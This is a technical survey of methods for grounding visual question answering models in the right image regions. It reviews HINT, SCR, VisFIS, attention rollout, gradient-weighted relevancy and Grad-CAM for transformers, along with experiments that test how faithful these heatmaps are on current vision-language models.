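The teams wanted to stop VQA models from guessing answers from the question alone. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built the VQA-CP ("changing priors") dataset to expose such guessing. They pooled questions from an existing VQA dataset, grouped them by their first few words and correct answer, and put each group entirely into either the training set or the test set. In the first version of VQA-CP, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

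A model given only the question scored 43.01% on VQA v2 and 15.95% on VQA-CP v2. The 2015 VQA network, which is also given the image, fell from 51.61% to 19.73%. Most of the experiments below start from the region-based network of Anderson and colleagues, which scores about 40% on VQA-CP.

### HINT

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) in 2019. It uses the human attention maps of Das and colleagues, which cover about 6% of the VQA data. Each region gets a human score that compares the average attention inside its box with the average outside:

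s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

The network's own score for a region, α, is the region's gradient total for the correct answer. The two scores are on different scales, so HINT compares only how they order the regions. It adds a penalty for every pair of regions r and r′ that the network and people put in opposite orders:

L = Σ |α(r′) − α(r)| + λ · L_task

L_task is the usual penalty for wrong answers, weighted by λ = 10. Suppose people rank a hydrant above the pavement and the pavement above the sky, while the network's gradient totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 0. Only the hydrant and the pavement are in the wrong order, so the ranking penalty is 0.3. This penalty disappears if the hydrant's total rises above 0.4, but also if all three totals become equal.

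HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.49% to 46.73% and on the ordinary VQA v2 data from 62.85% to 63.38%. For a model trained on VQA v2, the rank correlation between the network's region scores and the human scores rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

Applying the same ranking penalty to the network's attention weights did not help (39.37%). Selvaraju and colleagues argue that later layers can ignore a region even when its attention weight is high, whereas a gradient depends on all the layers. When they hid regions one at a time, the resulting changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. This is good evidence that gradients described this network better than attention weights did, although 0.48 is far from a close match.

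### Self-critical reasoning

Wu and Mooney noticed that a model can be sensitive to the right object and still give the wrong answer. In their example, a man is eating a banana, and the model answers "hot dog" because that answer is more common in training. The banana's region strongly influences the scores for both "banana" and "hot dog".

Their method, self-critical reasoning (SCR), starts with a set I of six objects that probably matter. It doesn't need a human ranking of them. Let S(a, v) be the gradient total of answer a for object v, and c the correct answer. One loss requires at least one object in the set to matter more for the correct answer than every object u outside it:

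L_infl = min over v in I of Σ max(S(c, u) − S(c, v), 0), summed over all u outside I

The object that gives this minimum is called v*. Another loss applies to a set B of up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and penalises them for depending on v* more than the correct answer does:

L_crit = Σ w(a) · (S(a, v*) − S(c, v*)), summed over all a in B

The weight w(a) is small for answers that mean nearly the same as the correct one, such as "cattle" for "cow".

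SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.5% when the objects came from people's written explanations, and to 49.2% when they came from human attention maps. A wrong prediction depended on v* more than the correct answer did on 19.6% of questions, down from 35.5%. On VQA v2, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

Two details in these results should have raised suspicion. First, SCR still reached 48.5% when the objects were those named in the question and answer, even though these sets included only slightly more than half of the objects in the human sets. Second, most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4%, while accuracy on questions about numbers fell from 11.9% to 10.9%.

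### Irrelevant and random cues

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) trained HINT and SCR with wrong cues. For irrelevant cues, they replaced each human score s with 1 − s, so that the least important regions became the most important. For random cues, they gave each region a random score, either fixed throughout training or redrawn in every pass through the data. The table shows percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2, with overall accuracy averaged over five runs.

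| Training | Test, all questions | Test, yes/no | Test, other | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 84.0 |
| HINT, human cues | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 73.9 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 71.2 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 72.0 |
| HINT, redrawn random cues | 48.1 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 71.9 |
| SCR, human cues | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 75.9 |
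| SCR, irrelevant cues | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 75.7 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 70.0 |
| SCR, redrawn random cues | 49.2 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 69.6 |
| Zero-answer penalty | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 78.0 |

Overall accuracy hardly depended on the cues. Differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.3), and models trained on human cues and models trained on wrong cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions.

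The last row is a method that uses no cues at all. It adds a penalty that is smallest when the model gives every possible answer a score of zero:

L = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, and P is the list of predicted scores. The added term penalises the model even when it is right. Shrestha and colleagues got 48.9% by applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training data.

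They conclude that all these methods work by regularisation, making the model fit its training data less closely so that it relies less on which answers were common. In the VQA-CP training set, "no" is more common than "yes", and in the test set the reverse is true. The original model gets 41.1% of yes/no questions right, which is worse than chance, so it can gain a lot just by answering "no" less often. HINT's formula suggests how random cues could have this effect. When the cues change in every pass, no ranking of the regions matches them for long, and the only lasting way to reduce the penalty is to make the gradients more equal, which constrains the model without directing it to particular regions.

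The case is strong, but parts of it are weaker. Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that really used the image would not lose so much accuracy on the training set. But guessing from answer frequencies works well there, so a model that stopped guessing could lose accuracy too. The choice between human and random cues also made some difference. With SCR, human cues were 2.9 points better than random ones on "other" questions but 4.4 points worse on yes/no questions, and these differences offset each other in the overall figures. Even so, SCR with human cues beat the original model by only 0.8 points on "other" questions.

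*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) extends the criticism to the VQA-CP benchmark. The paper points out that almost all published methods evaluated on the benchmark were designed to do well on its particular test set, which defeats the purpose of the test.

### Why a better map and higher accuracy are not enough

After training with HINT, a model's heatmaps look more like human attention and its answers are more often correct. Both improvements can happen even if the model doesn't use the highlighted regions.

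The map can improve because the training directly rewards a better map. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that adding the same function to every answer's score changes the gradients but not the answer. A model that answers from the question alone could therefore add a function of the hydrant's region to every score. Its heatmap would highlight the hydrant, and HINT's ranking penalty would be zero if people ranked the hydrant first, but the model would still give the same answer for any photograph. SCR offers some protection because it compares the gradients of different answers, but it does so only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

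Accuracy can improve without closer agreement with human attention, because the model no longer follows the answer frequencies it learned in training. Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT agreed best with human attention when trained with human cues, but the rank correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.01 for the original model and about 0.05 with random cues. With SCR, irrelevant cues led to better agreement than relevant ones. In 70% of the correct answers from HINT with human cues, and 80% of those from SCR, the region with the largest gradient was not among the three that people considered most relevant.

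Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) show in *VisFIS* that human cues can help when training also changes the image. Their method rewards a model for answering correctly when it sees only the important regions and for being unsure when it sees only the unimportant ones. It also pushes the gradients of unimportant regions towards zero and the whole saliency map towards the human one. They tested it on CLEVR-XAI questions with changed answer frequencies, using exact object masks as the cues.

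| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No cues | 36.80 |
| No cues, random regions hidden | 39.08 |
| HINT | 37.96 |
| SCR | 37.31 |
| VisFIS, correct cues | 43.78 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28 |

The location of the cues clearly matters here. The drop with random cues comes partly from the method itself, which then hides regions the model needs while still training it to give the right answer. A fairer baseline hides random regions and uses no cues, and VisFIS beats it by 4.7 points. With LXMERT, a transformer-based VQA model, the advantage over training without cues was only about one point.

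VisFIS also made the model more accurate without making its maps look more human. The maps' rank correlation with the correct regions was 0.23, compared with 0.29 for the original model. Ying and colleagues also compared individual predictions and found that answers with more human-like maps were much more likely to be correct when deletion tests suggested that the map was faithful, but that resemblance to the human map had almost no relation to accuracy when it was unfaithful.

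### Flawed cues and flawed tests

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that earlier experiments gave these methods little chance to work. The object detector that supplies the image regions often misses or misidentifies the relevant object. In their data from GQA, a VQA dataset with detailed object annotations, only 30% of the training questions had all the visual information needed to answer them. Researchers also matched cues to regions by position alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant when only 2.6 had the right content. A model might therefore learn to rely on a region labelled "dog" for a question about a cow.

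To fix this, Reich and Schultz described each object by word vectors for its name and attributes, so they could check and correct the descriptions during training. They left the test inputs uncorrected but also reported results for the test questions whose inputs contained all the relevant information. The table shows percent accuracy on those questions when answer frequencies differ from those in training.

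| Method | Usual training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| No cues | 55.92 | 62.54 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 64.34 |
| Attention alignment | 55.25 | 66.17 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 68.84 |

Much of the improvement came from correcting the inputs, since even the model without cues gained 6.6 points. Beyond that, HINT added 1.6 points, SCR 1.8, attention alignment 3.6 and VisFIS 6.3. Attention alignment, which had failed in the HINT experiments, now did better than HINT.

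The reply shows that bad cues can hide a real benefit, but it does not overturn the earlier result. Reich and Schultz report no training with random cues, so regularisation could explain part of the gains. Their best evidence against this is that matching cues by content as well as position, rather than by position alone, improved results by 2.4 points for VisFIS but only 0.7 for HINT. With LXMERT and corrected training, HINT lowered accuracy from 69.90% to 67.66%. There was no consistent benefit on questions with the human attention maps of Das and colleagues, the data HINT was designed for. VisFIS raised the share of well-grounded questions there from 8.4% to 18.7%, but accuracy stayed at 28.6%. Reich and Schultz note that the object annotations for these photographs are much sparser.

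In a follow-up paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) agree with Shrestha and colleagues about the benchmark. They found that the region-based network answered 36.15% of VQA-CP questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14.16% correctly with good grounding. They built a stricter test by changing the relevant object's description, for example from a cat to a dog, and keeping the question the same. On this test, the five models they tried answered at most 6% of questions correctly with bad grounding. Training on corrected inputs raised the region-based network's accuracy from 16.27% to 64.36%. High accuracy on such a test is much better evidence that a model uses the right object than high accuracy on VQA-CP, although the test uses edited descriptions rather than photographs.

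### Control cues in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now apply similar training to large vision-language models, usually through attention weights rather than gradients. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) trained a model's attention to follow human gaze. The share of the model's ten most attended image patches that fell within the human gaze area rose from 42% to 68%, and the paper calls this a key factor in the model's better performance. As with HINT, the overlap cannot establish what caused the improvement without a comparison to training on wrong gaze. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes such a comparison for attention maps. Training on uniform gaze targets produced diffuse maps, while training on real gaze produced maps focused on the objects in the robot's task. This shows that the maps follow their training target, but not that the robot depends on what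 they highlight.

The clearest positive result comes from *Attend to Evidence* (2026), which trained a model to attend to the image regions that contain the evidence for an answer. Shifting the target regions slightly lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points, leaving it 1.6 points above the same kind of training without attention targets. Random targets and targets that missed the evidence both did worse than no targets. The gain therefore depended on pointing the model to roughly the right place, unlike the gain from HINT.

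In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) got a result closer to that of Shrestha and colleagues. They recorded people's eye movements during 7,109 tasks involving charts, counting and visual search, and trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write out its reasoning with a point in the image for each step. In one version, the training examples included a step for every place a person had looked. As a control, they shuffled the gaze recordings between examples.

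| Training examples | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with human gaze (bits per fixation) |
|---|---|---|
| Every gaze point | 55.9 | 1.04 |
| Shuffled gaze points | 55.8 | 0.01 |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 |
| Gaze as an optional guide | 65.3 | 0.84 |

An agreement of zero means that the model's points predict human gaze no better than a uniform map. Training on real gaze taught the model to point where people look, but it answered no more accurately than a model trained on shuffled gaze, and both were much less accurate than a model trained without gaze. Using gaze as an optional guide gave slightly higher accuracy, but after further training with reinforcement learning, the guided and unguided models both reached 68.8%. The guided model still placed its points on or near the right target more often (84.1% versus 79.8%). Those points are part of the model's written output, so even a well-placed one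 does not show which parts of the image the model used internally.

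## What a heatmap means in a transformer

Grad-CAM depends on the grid that a convolutional layer produces, in which each cell corresponds to one part of the image. Most current vision-language models are transformers, which represent an image as a list of tokens and mix information between them. This makes it harder to treat a token's score as the score of one place in the image.

### Tokens and attention weights

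A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares, often 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each square into a list of numbers and adds a code for the square's position to make a patch token. With squares of that size, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. Classifiers usually add a class token, which doesn't represent any part of the image and is used to predict the class.

*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) describes the most widely used design for vision-language models. A vision transformer processes the image patches, and an adapter converts them to the format of word tokens. A language model then receives the image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence. Other models keep the two sequences separate and connect them through cross-attention, in which text tokens attend to image patches.

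Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads. A head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called its query, key and value. It compares each token's query with all the keys and turns the results into attention weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here d is the length of a query. Row i of A contains token i's attention weights over all tokens, which sum to 1. The head's output for token i is the sum of all the values, weighted by row i. The layer combines the outputs of its heads, adds the result to the token's previous vector through a residual connection, and then applies a small network to each token separately.

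To make a heatmap from attention weights, one can take the class token's row and arrange its 196 patch weights in a 14 × 14 grid. This leaves out the values that the weights multiply. A patch with a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0 adds nothing to the head's output, while a patch with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 5 adds 1.

### Why positions mix

After one attention layer, a patch token can contain information from the whole image. If the class token has an attention weight of 0.6 on the pavement token in the last layer, the pavement token may by then contain mostly information about the hydrant next to it.

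In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured the effect of this mixing in a six-layer text transformer that read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the first layer, the class token's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes. In the other five layers, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

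### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the input. It starts by averaging the attention weights of all heads in a layer. It then gives half of each token's share to the token itself, to represent the residual connection:

Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I

where I is the identity matrix. Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all L layers:

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

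The class token's row of R is the heatmap. Each entry is a sum over all paths from an input token to the class token, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

Consider three tokens, for the class, a hydrant and the pavement, in a network with two layers. In layer 1, the class and hydrant tokens read only from themselves, while the pavement token takes 0.8 from the hydrant and 0.2 from itself. In layer 2, the class token takes 0.2 from itself, 0.2 from the hydrant and 0.6 from the pavement. After the halving step, the pavement's row in layer 1 is (0, 0.4, 0.6) and the class token's row in layer 2 is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Rollout gives

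hydrant: 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.22

pavement: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The last layer's attention weight on the pavement token is three times its weight on the hydrant token, but rollout gives the hydrant slightly more weight than the pavement because the pavement token already contains part of the hydrant token's information.

In the verb experiment, rollout's correlation with the effect of replacing words was 0.71 at the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. The advantage nearly disappeared in a larger language model that classified film reviews, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

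Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout at the last layer but is much slower. For d layers and n tokens, the computation grows with dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for attention flow. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, these expressions differ by a factor of almost half a million.

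Rollout leaves out the values and the small network that processes each token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats R as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the tokens' contents change. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, likewise warn that such scores do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output. Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that rollout follows the network's routing of information more closely than gradient methods do. That may be true, but the route does not show which information changed the answer.

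Depth causes a further problem. If every token read equally from all tokens, the product over L layers would be

R = 2⁻ᴸ I + (1 − 2⁻ᴸ) U

where every entry of U is 1/n. After 12 layers, almost nothing but the flat matrix U would remain. Real attention is not uniform, but multiplying matrices of this kind still tends to make their rows more alike. Sixt and colleagues described a similar convergence in layer-wise relevance propagation.

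In language models, each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout towards the start of the sequence. *AtMan* (2023) reports that in a model that generates text, rollout instead produced large artefacts at the last two image patches, which the paper tentatively attributes to the same restriction.

### Gradient-weighted relevancy

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, criticise rollout for averaging heads that differ in importance and for mixing evidence for and against an answer. Their method weights each attention weight by its effect on the score S of the chosen answer:

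Ā = average over heads of (∂S/∂A ⊙ A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. The relevancy matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer, from first to last, updates it:

R ← R + Ā · R

In the hydrant example, suppose layer 2 has two heads. The class token's weights in head 1 are 0.4 on the hydrant and 0.4 on the pavement. In head 2 they are 0 and 0.8, so the averages are 0.2 and 0.6 as before. For the answer "red", the gradient is 2 for head 1's weight on the hydrant and −1 for head 2's weight on the pavement. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.8 and −0.8. The method sets the negative product to zero and averages over the two heads, which leaves 0.4 for the hydrant and 0 for the pavement.

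For the answer "grey", let the same two gradients be −1 and 1, so that layer 2 contributes 0 for the hydrant and 0.4 for the pavement. In layer 1, the pavement token's weight of 0.8 on the hydrant has a gradient of 0.5 for "grey" in both heads, which gives 0.4, and a negative gradient for "red", which gives 0. All other gradients are zero. For "grey", the hydrant therefore receives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through the pavement token.

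| Map | Hydrant | Pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Relevancy for "red" | 0.40 | 0 |
| Relevancy for "grey" | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Unlike rollout, this method gives each answer its own map. But like guided backpropagation, it discards negative evidence. The pavement lowers the score for "red" in this example, yet the map shows it as having no effect. The method also has the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found with gradients of scores.

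For VQA networks that keep words and patches apart, Chefer and colleagues use a separate matrix for the relevance of patches to words. It starts at zero, and each cross-attention layer in which words read from patches updates it:

R_text,image ← R_text,image + (R̄_text)ᵀ · Ā · R̄_image

R̄_text and R̄_image are rescaled relevancy matrices that account for earlier mixing among the words and among the patches.

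Dong and Crisan also multiply attention weights by gradients, but they keep a separate map for each layer and each token of the question. They studied four open models that answer questions about charts and found that no single map always captured how a model reached its answer. They concede that interpreting the maps "can be more of an art than a science".

### The dispute over attention as explanation

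Before transformers dominated the field, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text networks in which an LSTM processed the words in both directions and a single attention layer gave each word a weight. The tasks were classification, question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

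Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradients. With an LSTM encoder, the rank correlation on film reviews was 0.37. It rose to about 0.65 with a simpler encoder that processed each word separately, so they suspect that the LSTM lowers the correlation by mixing information between words before the attention layer. Transformers also mix information between tokens, in every layer.

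Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and left everything else unchanged. The output often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. One exception was medical records that indicated diabetes, where changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

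Different attention weights can give the same answer. For example, if the LSTM's states at two words would each produce a score of 0.9, any weighted average of them also produces 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments gave the search for alternative attention weights too much freedom. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the network that computes them and chose new ones for each text separately. A film review in their data averages 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so many different sets of weights can give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another explanation does not make the original one false.

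Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for classification. The simplest replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrained the network. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed there and the dataset could not show whether attention explains the network's predictions. On a diabetes dataset, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight networks from different random starts to measure how much attention varies from the starting point alone. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the substitute weights found by Jain and Wallace less surprising.

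A stricter test trained a whole new network, the adversary, to reproduce the original network's predictions with different attention weights:

loss = difference in predictions − λ · difference in attention

On film reviews, the adversary's attention was very different from the original model's, but its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The final test gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context, and the table shows that network's F1 scores.

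| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every task, and the adversary's weights usually hurt it. Attention had therefore learned something about which words matter for the task. But this does not show that the LSTM based its predictions on those words, because a list of relevant words compiled by a doctor might help the simple network just as much.

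Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. They accept that their adversarially trained models should concern anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention weights. The two papers therefore disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest.

Later work found problems with the adversary test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary must also copy the original network's mistakes, which pushes it towards similar attention. The paper adds that nobody can tell whether different weights are misleading or another valid explanation without knowing which explanations are plausible. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train adversaries to produce different attention for question answering and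 sentence inference, so the result for classification may not extend to VQA. That result is also hard to transfer from a network with one attention layer to a vision-language model with hundreds of heads.

### Sink tokens

In transformers, some tokens, known as attention sinks, receive a lot of attention although their content is irrelevant to the answer. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) notes that attention in vision-language models can concentrate on these tokens. Sinks likely form because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Even when a head has little to contribute, its weight must go somewhere, and placing it on a token with a value close to zero affects the head's output least.

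Suppose an attention head puts a weight of 0.7 on a patch of empty sky, 0.2 on a hydrant and 0.1 on the pavement. The gradients of the answer's score with respect to these weights are 0, 5 and 1. An attention map shows the sky as by far the brightest patch. Multiplying each weight by its gradient corrects this error, giving contributions of 0 for the sky, 1 for the hydrant and 0.1 for the pavement. Rollout does not correct it because it uses only the weights.

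The sky is still not entirely without effect. If someone blocks it before the softmax, its share goes to the other two patches, and the head's contribution rises from 1.1 to 3.67. The sink had been holding the head's influence down. Wahba and colleagues estimate the effect of blocking a set of tokens B with a formula that takes this into account:

fall in score ≈ Σ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σ Aⱼ), summed over all j in B

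Gⱼ is the gradient for token j, and Ḡ is the attention-weighted average of the gradients, which is 1.1 here. For the sky, the formula gives 0.7 × (0 − 1.1) / 0.3 = −2.57, which corresponds to the rise from 1.1 to 3.67. For the hydrant, it gives a fall of 0.98.

They use this estimate to choose which heads to include in a heatmap for each generated word. For the word "sheep" in one caption, they kept 71 of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model. The heatmap combines the positive gradients of those heads and leaves out the attention weights. This avoids attention sinks, but the heatmap again measures sensitivity rather than contribution, since a patch with a small attention weight can still have a large gradient.

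The choice of which word to map also needs care, because the map for one word may show evidence that the model is using for the next. Wahba and colleagues found that the map for "a" in "a horse" can highlight the horse before the model has generated the noun.

### Grad-CAM without a feature map

Many researchers still apply Grad-CAM to transformers. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how these researchers justify doing so. Wall, Wang and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onwards that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept about 550 that were freely available from major computer-vision conferences, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS or the journal IEEE Access. Of these, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a model that is at least partly a transformer.

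| Support for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified the adaptation or cited one that they followed | 26 |
| Cited a suitable adaptation but did not say whether they used it | 18 |
| Cited only a software library | 17 |
| Cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The 26 papers with proper support contained 13 different adaptations, so the other authors had no standard version to take for granted. Most of the 175 papers used the maps only as illustrations, but 40 used them as part of the method or a quantitative analysis, where an unclear procedure can also affect the results.

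A transformer has no convolutional grid or channels, so whoever makes the heatmap must choose substitutes. Wall and colleagues list six candidates in each layer: the tokens after either of two normalisation steps, the attention weights, and the outputs of the heads, of the small network applied to each token, and of the whole layer. The channel weights can come from the gradient at the class token or from the average gradient over the patch tokens. For a standard vision transformer with 12 layers, these choices give 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 maps, and plain attention weights add 12 more. Wall and colleagues computed such maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

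The output of the last layer shows how much the choice of gradient matters. Only the class token goes on to the classifier, so the gradient at every patch token is zero. The class token's gradients for two channels might be, for example, 1 and −1, with channel values of 3 and 1 at the dog and 1 and 2 at the grass.

| Source of the channel weights | Dog | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Average over patch tokens | 0 | 0 |
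| Class token | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1, set to 0 |

The patch average gives a blank map, while the class token gives a convincing picture of the dog. But that layer's patch tokens can no longer affect the answer. The picture shows that the dog's tokens resemble what the classifier responds to in the class token, not that the network used them.

Combining attention heads creates a similar ambiguity. If a patch scores 2 in one head and −3 in another, adding the scores and then setting negative values to zero gives 0, while setting negative values to zero first gives 2. Either order is valid, but a reader needs to know which one a paper uses.

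The target of the gradient also varies, and may be a class's score, its probability or a measure of how well an image matches a text. The Grad-CAM procedure most often adopted in the audit, that of the vision-language model ALBEF, has two versions. One uses attention among patches in the last layer of the image encoder and takes the gradient of a similarity score. The other uses attention from words to patches in the third layer of the encoder that combines image and text, and takes the gradient of a matching score. Both are called Grad-CAM, but only the second uses layers in which words and patches interact.

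The audit leaves out other journals and conferences and most preprints. Its search took place in April 2026, so that year is incomplete. It counts relatives of Grad-CAM, such as Score-CAM, and some models that combine convolutional layers with a transformer, where the original Grad-CAM may need less adaptation. Classifying the papers required judgement, and some authors may have used well-defined code without describing it. The percentages may not hold for the whole field, but 101 of 175 is too large a share to blame on a few careless authors.

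Wall and colleagues checked what the papers reported and did not test whether any of the heatmaps were faithful. How well a paper documents a heatmap does not establish whether the map highlights the patches that the network used.

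## How faithful heatmaps are on current vision-language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test heatmaps on open vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They remove parts of the image or the question and check how the answer changes. Computing gradients and attention maps requires access to the network's weights, so outsiders cannot run these tests on closed models. Most heatmap methods beat random maps, though often only slightly, and the best method varies between studies.

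### When the answer survives deletion

Deletion tests have a particular weakness on these models because a model may reach the same answer from the rest of the input. Lan, Walter and colleagues (*Seeing without Looking*, 2026) measured how often this happens on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. They took the questions whose correct answer is yes and edited the object out in three ways. The figures are for Qwen3-VL-32B, the largest model they tested.

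| Photograph | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 96% |
| Object's pixels painted black | 90% |
| Whole box around the object painted black | 74% |
| Object replaced with an unrelated one | 35% |

Without any image, all seven models fell to nearly chance accuracy, so the question alone was not enough to produce these answers. Much of the support for "yes" must have come from the rest of the photograph. A baseball field, for example, makes a baseball glove likely. The outline of a black shape can also reveal the object, which may partly explain why covering the whole box had a larger effect.

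Lan and colleagues also found that the margin between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank when the object disappeared, even though the answer often stayed the same. A test that counts only changed answers misses this kind of dependence on the object.

*Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) examines the case in which the text makes the image unnecessary. The usual image test removes the highest-ranked patches from the full image (deletion) and, separately, adds them to a heavily blurred one (insertion), keeping the question intact throughout. The score is the model's average probability for its answer during insertion minus the average during deletion. If the question alone is enough to give the answer a probability of 1, both averages are 1 and every map scores 0, so a map of exactly the right object does no better than random dots.

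One illustration uses the question "Is there a tennis racket?" and a map made from a human-drawn box around the racket. Deleting the boxed region hardly changes the model's confidence, so the map scores low on faithfulness. The box marks where the racket is, which may not be what the model used. If the model would have said yes to any photograph, that low score is correct. It is harder to say what a faithful map should show when either the image or the text alone would have been enough to answer the question.

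Ky and colleagues ran the image test and a matching text test, which removes words, on eight heatmap methods. The models were LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL. The questions came from three benchmarks, chosen because they make guessing from the text harder. To compare the two rankings of the methods, the team used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

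The result was −0.06. Nine methods, including a random map, make 36 pairs, of which 17 were in the same order on the image and text scores and 19 were in opposite orders. With LLaVA-1.5 on the CVBench benchmark, for instance, attention rollout had the second-best image score and the worst text score.

Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy between image and text and conclude that separate tests are unreliable. Redundancy probably contributes, but a method can also be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words. Rollout's bias towards early tokens, for example, could worsen its ranking of the words without much effect on its ranking of the patches. Nine rankings are also very few, and even a τ of 0.50 on MMStar, a benchmark meant to require the image, was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It is safer to conclude that a good score on one input is weak evidence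 of a good score on the other.

### A joint test of image and text

To measure how image and text work together, Ky and colleagues remove the highest-ranked parts of both. Let f be the model's probability for its original answer. At each step of the deletion they compute

synergy = f(nothing removed) − f(image part removed) − f(text part removed) + f(both removed)

They repeat this as the share removed grows from 0 to 100%, then do the reverse, adding parts to a blurred image and a blanked question, and average the results. The table uses invented probabilities of 0 and 1 for a map that highlights the right patches and words.

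| What the model needs | Nothing removed | Image part removed | Text part removed | Both removed | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Text only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

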